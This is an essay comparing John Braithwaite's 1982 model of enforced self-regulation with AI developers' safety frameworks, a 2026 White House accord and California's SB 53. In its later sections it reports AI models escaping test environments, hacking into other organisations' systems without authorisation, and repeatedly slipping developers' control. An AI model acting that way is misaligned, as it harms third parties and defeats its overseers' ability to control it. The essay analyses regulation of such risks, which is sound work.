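# John Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation and AI developers' safety frameworks

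## Braithwaite's 1982 proposal and the mine safety rules behind it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own rules for handling severe risks. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. What would it take to make those rules binding?

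*From Principles to Rules* (2024) classes the developers' safety policies and voluntary commitments as self-regulation, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had judged "will likely be insufficient" on its own for frontier AI models. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite had considered whether self-regulation was enough in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), an article about drug companies, coal mines and corporate accounts. Under voluntary self-regulation, a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation instead, in which the company still writes the rules, but the state approves them and breaches are punishable by law.

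### Able to police themselves, but not always willing

Braithwaite began by arguing that governments would never pay for enough inspectors to check every workplace, factory and set of books. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45% of its members for violations of federal securities rules. In 1969 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. These figures measure how many dealers were inspected, but not how good the inspections were.

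On quality he relied on interviews, part of a research programme that covered more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies. At the Australian subsidiary of one American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters turned up unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector, for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Company inspectors could also do things that the law did not let officials do. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff wrote down "100%" whenever a test showed a drug to be under strength, so he slipped weak samples into the run to see who would report them. (Braithwaite had often promised confidentiality and so does not cite his interviews, and he was describing the more reputable firms. A sceptic cannot check much of this.)

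Braithwaite thought self-regulation depended on a company's willingness as well as its ability. He thought a voluntary programme would stop violations that cost the company money and violations that cost nothing to stop. It would also stop a few profitable ones, where managers want their staff to take rules seriously. One drug company, for example, had scrapped a slightly overstrength batch that the government would probably never have noticed. He expected managers to ignore their own inspectors about other profitable violations. His proposal tries to keep the benefit of the company's knowledge while using the law to make the company willing to comply.

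### The model in six parts

Braithwaite's scheme comes down to six requirements:

1. The company writes its own rules, fitted to its own circumstances. The government compels it to do so.
2. The rules must meet minimum standards that the legislature has set.
3. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, after citizens' groups and other interested parties have had a chance to comment. Braithwaite calls this ratification.
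4. A compliance group inside the company, independent of the managers it checks, enforces the rules at the company's expense.
5. The group's director must report to the regulator whenever management overrules the group. A director who fails to do so is criminally liable.
6. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law. The regulator audits the compliance group and makes spot checks of its own.

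The minimum standards matter because without them a regulator could approve almost anything. In Braithwaite's examples, a legislature could tell the mine safety agency to reject any company's rules that were not likely to produce better results than the existing statute, or to manage its approvals so that deaths and injuries fell by half by a given year. Five of the twenty largest American coal producers had fewer than six lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours of work, while another large producer, Westmoreland Coal, had 21. The legislature could also make the record of those five the standard for every company.

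Braithwaite wanted the approved rules to vary by company, drawing on an argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm weighs the cost of complying against the expected penalty for not complying, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. When a regulator tightens a standard, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty stays roughly the same. The firms that still comply perform better, but more firms choose not to comply, and at some point overall performance gets worse. Companies with old plants reach that point at a less strict standard than companies about to build new ones. A regulator that approves rules company by company can therefore set stricter standards for those that can comply cheaply. This argument assumes that detection and penalties stay fixed, and a regulator that can raise them along with the standard can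 partly avoid the problem. Braithwaite still wanted some rules to be the same for every company. He thought the limit on coal dust should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that could not meet it should close.

The most unusual part of the proposal is the duty to report when management overrules the compliance group. The group's routine reports would stay confidential, because inspectors would write less frankly if they expected the regulator to read everything. The matter would go to the regulator only if management let a violation continue or refused to discipline the people responsible. Braithwaite predicted that most managers would then give way rather than face an investigation and the publicity. He conceded that this might give the compliance director too much power and push companies beyond what the rules were meant to require. Readers of his drafts worried more that no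 such group could ever be truly independent of its employer.

### Why a company's own rules might be easier to enforce

Braithwaite uses accounting to show how letting a company write the rules can help the prosecutor. Most countries prosecuted companies that failed to report "true and fair" accounts or to use accepted accounting standards. Accountants disagreed about what those phrases meant, so a prosecuted company had little trouble finding an eminent expert to defend its methods. Legislatures could write more precise rules, but a single detailed rulebook would have to suit backyard businesses, banks and multinationals, and accounts tailored too closely to the state's needs would serve a company badly when it had investments to weigh. Legislatures therefore mostly settled for vague rules.

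If each company writes its own accounting rules, an agency approves them, and investors can read them, then any departure from the rules is by definition unacceptable accounting. The prosecutor only has to argue about whether the company followed its rules, not about what good accountancy requires. The rules can be short and precise because they cover only one company's affairs, but companies would presumably be harder to compare. Braithwaite asked for "acceptable comparability" and did not explain how an agency would get it from thousands of separate rulebooks.

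The other advantages he claimed follow from the same idea. The first is that rules can fit each workplace. One set of officials told some Australian meatworks to wash their floors often to keep the food clean, while another told them to keep the floors dry to protect workers carrying knives. Each plant could write its own rule with its employees and propose a solution that the two agencies would never have agreed on.

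Rules should also be faster to revise. When research turns up a new industrial carcinogen, a general rule can take years because every affected industry objects to the draft. A regulator could instead tell all companies at once to write stricter rules. While reluctant companies haggled, the others would already be following their new rules. Braithwaite added that an exception for one company would set no precedent for others. That seems optimistic, because a competitor refused the same exception would surely cite it, even if it weren't legally binding.

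Braithwaite argued that letting companies write their own rules would help innovation, because government rules tend to lock in the techniques in use when they were written. Executives at leading drug companies complained to him that federal rules sometimes forced them to use second-best methods of quality control. Some experiments would fail, and he counted on a watchful regulator and damages suits to limit the harm. He also expected people to be more committed to rules they had written. One drug executive had told him that if the company fudged its research results, it was the health department's job to find out. That attitude is harder to maintain toward rules the company wrote itself, though Braithwaite conceded that it becomes easier if an agency has vetoed the company's first draft. The state would also save money, since companies would pay for most of the inspections.

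Nearly all of this was prediction, because nobody was using the full model. Braithwaite suggested looking for evidence in partial versions of it.

### Coal-mine roof plans

Braithwaite's best-developed case was American coal mining, where roof falls were the leading cause of fatal accidents. The right way to support a roof depends on the rock and the mining method, so a single national rule is hard to write. Dennis Ryan and Ronald Schell, two officials at the US Department of Labor, explain in *Criminal Sanctions under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (1983) that Congress turned to individual plans in 1969 because it doubted that regulations could cover every hazard a particular mine might have. The statute, now section 862 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, requires each operator to adopt a printed roof control plan suited to the mine's conditions and approved by the Secretary.

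The operator drafts the plan and submits it to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). In 1982, as Braithwaite describes it, the regulations set out separate standards for seven types of roof support, which the agency could use to judge plans. An operator could also propose its own design if it satisfied the agency's district manager that miners would have no less protection. Federal officials told Braithwaite that the agency had reversed some approvals after local miners protested.

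Once MSHA approves a plan, Ryan and Schell write, the agency enforces it as if it were a mandatory safety standard. A mine operator challenged this, and in 1976 a federal appeals court sided with the government. At the time they wrote, each violation carried a civil penalty of up to $10,000. A wilful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $25,000, up to a year in prison, or both. After a first conviction, the maximums rose to $50,000 and five years. A violation was wilful if the operator deliberately disobeyed or recklessly disregarded a standard.

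Prosecutors used these powers after a roof fall at a Vanhoose Coal Company mine killed one miner and injured another. The company had not followed its approved roof plan. A plea was entered in the federal court for eastern Kentucky in April 1981, and a mine official received sixty days in prison in the case. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had approved.

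Such cases came late, however. Ryan and Schell count six criminal prosecutions under the mining statute in the ten years after 1969, two of which led to sanctions. After Congress amended the law in 1977, there were more than 25, all ending in a conviction or a plea. These totals cover all mine safety crimes, but the two officials list five cases from 1980 to 1982 that involved breaches of plans, including Vanhoose. Operators had needed approved roof plans since 1969, so rules of this kind can evidently be in force for years with very little prosecution.

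The 1977 law also let an operator, or the miners' representative, petition to replace a standard at a particular mine. The petitioner had to show that another method would always protect miners at least as well, or that the standard itself made that mine less safe. By Braithwaite's count, the agency had granted about 600 such petitions since 1977. It had fined a few companies for breaking the substitute rules. Officials attributed the small number of citations to companies' commitment to rules they had asked for. That may be right, but there would also be few citations if inspectors seldom checked.

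The roof-plan scheme was still in force decades after the article. FindLaw's text of the regulation, current to January 2025, requires each operator to "develop and follow" a plan approved by the district manager, and MSHA's *Roof Control and Ground Support Plan Review Procedures* (2020) sets out how the agency's staff should review one. Under the 2013 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Roof control plan-approval criteria*, officials apply the criteria mine by mine and accept a plan that departs from them if it keeps effective control of the roof. MSHA's *Evaluation and revision of roof control plan* requires operators to propose changes when conditions or accidents show the plan to be inadequate, and to review the mine's accident record at least every six months.

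### What the mines lacked

Roof plans have four of the six parts of Braithwaite's proposal: the company's own rules, the minimum standards, the approval and the legal penalty. They lack the compliance group and its director's duty to report. The closest equivalent to that group in a coal mine was the pre-shift examiner, a miner who checked for hazards before each shift and recorded any violations in a book. Federal inspectors read the book and cited the operator for any it had still not fixed. But the examiner only made a quick safety round and did not audit the company.

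Braithwaite looked elsewhere for the missing parts, chiefly to the quality units that federal rules required in drug-testing laboratories. He could also cite civil aviation as an example of public enforcement of private rules. An airline proposes the flight path, approach altitudes and survival equipment for a new route, the national authority approves them, and in Australia a breach could mean prison. He concluded that all the key elements already existed in practice but that no regulator had put them together. His conclusion holds for the two broad elements he had in mind, public enforcement of privately written rules and publicly monitored enforcement inside the company. It is less convincing for the director's criminal liability. His closest precedent is the pre-shift examiner, whom the government could in theory prosecute for failing to report a serious violation, but he had found no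 case where it had.

Braithwaite meant the model to work alongside other forms of regulation. He considered voluntary self-regulation the cheapest choice where little was at stake, such as the durability of toys (as opposed to their safety). Small firms could not support an independent compliance group, so government inspectors would keep visiting them. A small firm could still write its own rules, pick a standard package from the regulator or copy another company's rules from a public register. Large firms would get fewer visits, and the regulator would spend the time it saved on companies that "play fast and loose". He left the size of penalties, the treatment of intent and the constitutional questions for later. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, Braithwaite (2022) still argues for a mix of strategies against corporate crime, including punishment.

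### Responsive Regulation

Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres revised the proposal in chapter 4 of *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They kept its six parts and the example of Vanhoose, which was still the only imprisonment of its kind that they knew of. They left out the remark that companies' commitment explained why there were few citations.

Ayres and Braithwaite say more explicitly that "enforced" means both that the state requires the company to regulate itself and that the state can enforce the resulting rules. They distinguish this from coregulation, in which an industry association writes common rules under some government oversight. They also give outsiders a larger role. Public interest groups would comment on draft rules, sit on the company's inspection group where feasible (a union on a workplace safety group, for instance), and be told when management overruled that group.

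A further addition deals with companies that would rather not write their own rules. The regulator could publish a default set that applies to any company without approved rules. It might write defaults that suit most firms, which would save small companies the trouble of drafting. Or it might make the defaults deliberately strict, so that the burden of arguing for milder rules falls on the company, which has the most information and the best lawyers.

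The larger change is that Ayres and Braithwaite make enforced self-regulation one step in a sequence. They do not present it as the best approach, or even as a desirable one in most circumstances. They draw the sequence as a pyramid for a whole industry. The state starts with self-regulation and, if companies abuse that freedom, moves up to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and at the top to rules with automatic punishment. Another pyramid applies to a single firm. The regulator should begin with persuasion and, if the firm does not respond, move through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal prosecution to suspending and finally revoking its licence. This pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

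The steps matter because a regulator with one drastic power often cannot use it. For example, a television station knows that a regulator won't take it off the air over a minor breach. Gradual steps give the regulator a believable response to each level of defiance. They also make stalling less effective, since a company that drags out negotiations faces rising penalties. On this account, voluntary rules work best when companies expect something stricter to follow if the voluntary rules fail. The evidence for that was suggestive at most. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies had found a group that held enormous powers, such as closing down a business, and hardly ever used them, but its data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

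## Voluntary AI safety frameworks and the White House accord of 2026

Frontier developers' rules began as voluntary self-regulation, the bottom level of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The text of the pledges, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied promises about particular models only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered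 substantially the same issues.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. They would state what level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

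The resulting frameworks are very similar. A typical one lists a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a level of capability at which each becomes serious. It specifies how the company will test for that level, what safeguards will follow, and who in the company decides. It usually allows the company to revise it.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

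In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed by then against a rubric based on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

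The researchers could score only what a company had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, and one that scored high may not have done what it said. An inspector with inside access could verify what each company had done, but the commitments did not provide for one.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, with narrow exceptions. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue actor recklessly scaling up its own models. Version 2 let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic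 will do alone from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding, and regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers will examine.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it made the change because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the political mood had turned against regulation. It also said that some safeguards for the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

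Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, read an early draft and discussed it with *Time* magazine. Painter thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, and worried that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly without any one moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic may have been right that the old promise was unwise, but it made that judgement alone, about a rule meant mainly to constrain it. Braithwaite wanted companies to be able to revise their rules quickly. A drug company that found a better method of quality control, for example, should be able to drop an old test at once. But the regulator had to agree to the change. Under his model, Anthropic would have had to persuade an agency, and outsiders could have objected before it dropped the promise.

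The argument about competitors is also much weaker under Braithwaite's model. Competition is a good reason for one company not to bind itself while its rivals are free, but a minimum standard would bind the rivals too, except for some foreign developers that an American standard would not reach.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models entered computer systems they were not supposed to reach. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude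 models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing.

The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
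3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements. It states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories committed to the measures whether or not that happens.

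Trump described the accord to reporters as "morally binding." Before its release, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. A company that lied to the public about its controls might break ordinary consumer-protection law, but that was true before the accord.

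The accord was signed quickly, and the details came later. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last layer, review by a board committee, is worded more softly. Companies "will aim to" have the committee review compliance by the same January date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline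 for finishing their work.

### Readings of the accord as self-regulation

Commentators largely agree that the accord is a form of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it formalises industry self-regulation as Washington's response to the safety failures. Duball likewise describes the United States as sticking to a self-regulatory framework, and calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. *From Principles to Rules* had also classed the developers' earlier policies as self-regulation.

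Commentators disagree about whether the accord is enough. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and sees a path toward a self-regulation standard, though other questions remain open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed the accord, were also cautious, and each called it "a start".

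Few writers seem to have applied Braithwaite's model to AI frameworks by name. Neither Mascellino nor Basu makes the comparison, so the one that follows is this report's own.

| Braithwaite's model | The accord |
|---|---|
| The state compels each company to write rules | Companies write their own controls voluntarily |
| The legislature sets minimum standards | Each company sets its own minimum internal standards |
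| A regulator approves the rules after public comment | No approval; a task force meets the companies and agrees dates |
| An independent compliance group enforces the rules | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee check the controls |
| The group's director must report overrulings to the regulator | Teams and auditors report to the board committee |
| Breaches are punishable, and the regulator audits the group | No legal penalty; each company hires its own auditor |

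The resemblance is almost entirely in the fourth row, where the accord is quite detailed. In one way it goes further than the basic model, by requiring an outside auditor as well as an internal team. (Braithwaite assumed both in his accounting example, where outside audits were already normal.) But an auditor the company hires is a poor substitute for a regulator who can turn up uninvited. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. In the 1982 model, the regulator audits the people who do the checks.

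Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into". Braithwaite, who rated company inspectors above government ones, would have accepted much of this. But he worried that companies would be unwilling to act on what they know, and the accord gives them little incentive to do so when it is expensive.

### Can an internal team be independent?

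The accord depends heavily on its internal team, so it is open to the objection that most troubled readers of Braithwaite's drafts: a compliance group can never be fully independent of its employer. Braithwaite agreed, but argued that the group could still be independent enough to be useful, and he distinguished two ways it might fail.

One danger is that inspectors may come to care more about the company's output than about its rules. Based on his interviews in drug companies, Braithwaite thought people exaggerated this danger. Compliance staff there mostly gained prestige and promotion by finding problems and getting them fixed, and the companies wanted them to be strict because a defective drug meant lawsuits and unhappy customers. Where workers' own safety was at stake, he suggested adding union or worker representatives to the compliance group for terms too short for management to win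 them over.

The other is pressure from managers. When a drug was in short supply, a marketing manager might press the quality control manager to pass a batch that was almost good enough. Braithwaite's remedy was to have the head of compliance report to the chief executive or an audit committee of the board, never to manufacturing or marketing. Compliance staff in a subsidiary should depend on the central compliance group for their jobs and bonuses. In some American companies, only the president could overrule a decision on a batch, and had to do so in writing. Braithwaite expected presidents to do this rarely, since one batch matters little to the whole company and overruling a safety objection could be ruinous if customers were hurt.

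This last argument applies poorly to frontier AI. A developer has only a few major models, so holding one back is a much bigger loss than losing a batch of pills. The chief executive may have the most to gain from overruling the safety team. The accord's board committee helps because it gives the team a way to bypass the chief executive. It also matches Braithwaite's advice to give compliance staff access to outside directors.

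But Braithwaite did not think reporting lines were sufficient. He thought the best protection was external, making the compliance director criminally liable for staying silent. If the agency later discovered an uncorrected violation, it could subpoena the compliance group's reports and see whether the director had known. He thought a handful of prosecutions would persuade directors to put the company at risk before themselves. He also suggested requiring the director to sign a quarterly declaration that the company had either fixed or reported each violation, and requiring companies to explain to the regulator why they had dismissed a compliance director. The accord roughly adopts an option he listed in a footnote among the "weaker" ones, which was to have the group report overrulings to the board or to a committee of outside directors.

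Even with all of this in place, Braithwaite conceded, managers could cut the group's budget, refuse its travel requests or give it bad offices. Part of his answer was that a chief executive needs the cooperation of many departments and cannot keep antagonising any of them, so a compliance group led by a senior person can acquire real power. He had seen such groups win arguments against executives who put profit first. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it came mainly from the more reputable drug companies, in an industry that was already regulated, and an AI developer's new internal team would start with less support.

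### Who should read the team's reports?

One way to strengthen such a team would be to send everything it writes to the government. American drug regulators considered this in the 1970s, after allegations that companies had been replacing animals that became ill during drug tests. In 1978, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules requiring every drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit, which had to give its reports to management so that managers could no longer claim they had not been told.

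The FDA had planned to read the reports too. Companies objected that units would stop writing frankly, and their reports would turn into public relations, if they expected officials to read the findings and consumer groups to obtain them through freedom of information requests. The FDA gave way and adopted a policy of not asking for a unit's findings or for records of what the company had done about them. Its inspectors still checked that each unit had proper systems, and a court could still order the company to hand over those documents.

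Braithwaite thought the companies had a point, but he didn't want to leave the regulator uninformed. His solution was the duty to report overrulings, which lets a company keep its routine reports private only as long as it follows the compliance group's advice. Government inspectors can still prosecute if they find an uncorrected violation on their own. He admitted that it was awkward for a government to leave unread reports that might reveal lawbreaking, but argued that without frank reports most of those violations would never be discovered.

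The accord keeps only the private half of this bargain. Its teams and auditors report to the board, but none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government when management rejects their advice. Anthropic's risk reports have the opposite problem. Publishing them gives outsiders something to check, but staff have reason to word them carefully when they know that competitors, journalists and litigants will read them. A company could keep a franker internal version, but outsiders would then again need some way to learn when managers had ignored it.

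A case of this kind was in the news on the day of the signing. *The New York Times* reported, in Basu's summary, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such a warning should now reach the internal team and the board committee, which could insist on a fix or drop the matter. Under Braithwaite's model, the compliance director would have to report the executives' decision to the regulator or face prosecution. This duty would apply only if the warning came from the compliance group and concerned a breach of the approved rules, so it would not extend to a danger the rules had never covered.

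## California's SB 53 and the dispute over OpenAI's framework

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lets California penalise large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. A year before signing SB 53, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill after eight members of Congress wrote to him calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

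### What the act requires

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some publishing and reporting duties, but only large ones face civil penalties.

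SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

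The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The act does not set any thresholds or safeguards, so a developer that set its thresholds very high could still meet the requirement to describe its approach to them.

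Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification, which nobody has to accept. A decision like Anthropic's to drop its promise to pause therefore needs only a published explanation.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FDA, by contrast, agreed not to ask for companies' findings. The public cannot obtain California's summaries through records requests.

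Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

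The act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and pass them to officers and directors every quarter.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements about compliance, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework.

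### Enforceable but never approved

SB 53 has two of the six parts of Braithwaite's model: the state compels the company to write rules and can punish it for breaking them. This comparison is the report's own. No official has to approve a framework before it takes effect. The ten topics are minimum standards only in a weak sense, because a developer must write about them but decides for itself how safe to be. The developer must describe its internal governance, but it doesn't need an independent compliance group.

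SB 53's whistleblower rules are its closest equivalent to the duty to report that Braithwaite proposed for compliance directors. The rules protect an employee who tells the state that management has ignored a breach, whereas Braithwaite would have prosecuted a director who failed to report it. The difference matters a lot in an industry with few employers, where an employee with a legal right to speak may still choose not to.

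Braithwaite's article describes a close match for this arrangement. Under the Clean Water Act, companies that produced, distributed or stored oil had to write their own plans for preventing and dealing with spills, following guidelines from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred, but a company that departed from its plan still faced a civil penalty of $5,000 a day. Braithwaite noted that the EPA had gone further than he proposed by enforcing private rules that no official had approved.

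A professional engineer had to certify that each oil-spill plan followed good engineering practice. SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to certify a framework, and there may not yet be settled good practice to certify it against. Instead, the law requires developers to publish their frameworks, so anyone can read them and look for breaches.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had since broken the law at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, writes that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories: cyber offence;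 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The reports on all three releases gave no tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older, separate policy that it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that policy, it rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber capability. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

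The complaint that OpenAI owed the public four tiers per release is weak, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded more loosely than Forlini describes. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, because it calls its whole approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It sets three tiers for loss of control, but describes those as exploratory too, except where they concern AI self-improvement. OpenAI also does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model.

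The narrower complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. OpenAI also writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks, without limiting this to what is practicable. It adds that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk, and documents the results in the transparency reports SB 53 requires. If OpenAI did not assess loss of control for these models, it seems to have departed from its framework; if it did, the act required it to publish a summary. OpenAI's best defence would be that its reports included the relevant tests under another name, as they did the cyber tests. A reader who knows that Astra is "critical" for cyber can guess that it belongs in the top cyber tier, but Forlini found no section corresponding to loss of control.

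Pointing to the Preparedness Framework doesn't settle the dispute either, because OpenAI designated the newer document as its framework under the California act, and the act penalises a developer for failing to follow the designated one. OpenAI could argue that the older policy is at least as strict, but Chrysler lost a case in 1979 with a similar argument. Chrysler held a federal certificate to sell its vehicles, issued after it had submitted specifications that might affect emissions. It broke some of the specifications and argued that the vehicles still met the federal emission standards, but a federal appeals court upheld the penalties. Braithwaite concluded that company-specific rules must be enforceable even when breaking them does not breach the general standard behind them.

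That reasoning fits SB 53 well because the act has no general standard for a developer to fall back on. But it does not bind a California court, and the case against Chrysler was easier to prove. An agency had approved Chrysler's application, and a vehicle either matches a specification or doesn't. OpenAI could find experts to support its position on whether it was "appropriate and practicable" to give Astra a tier, just as companies accused of unfair accounts could once find experts to support theirs.

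The Midas Project cannot take its complaint to court itself. Only the Attorney General can.

### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI two months later, but over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It claims that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

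The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and the introduction does not specify which internal policies OpenAI broke. The complaint could still include a claim based on SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets prosecutors rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53 also preserves existing remedies, so the state can use the older laws whether or not it relies on the new one.

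Under SB 53 the state would only have to show that OpenAI had departed from its framework, whereas a prosecutor who alleges deception or a nuisance also has to argue about what the public understood or how much danger the company created. One reason to take this harder route may be that SB 53 fits the July attack badly. Mission Local reports that the state did not think the incident met the act's reporting threshold, which is plausible because much of the definition concerns death or injury. Still, a developer can break its framework without causing a reportable incident. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause their development.

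The complaint also suggests that the state learns little when it has no inspectors. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Under Braithwaite's model, the regulator would already have been auditing the company's compliance group.

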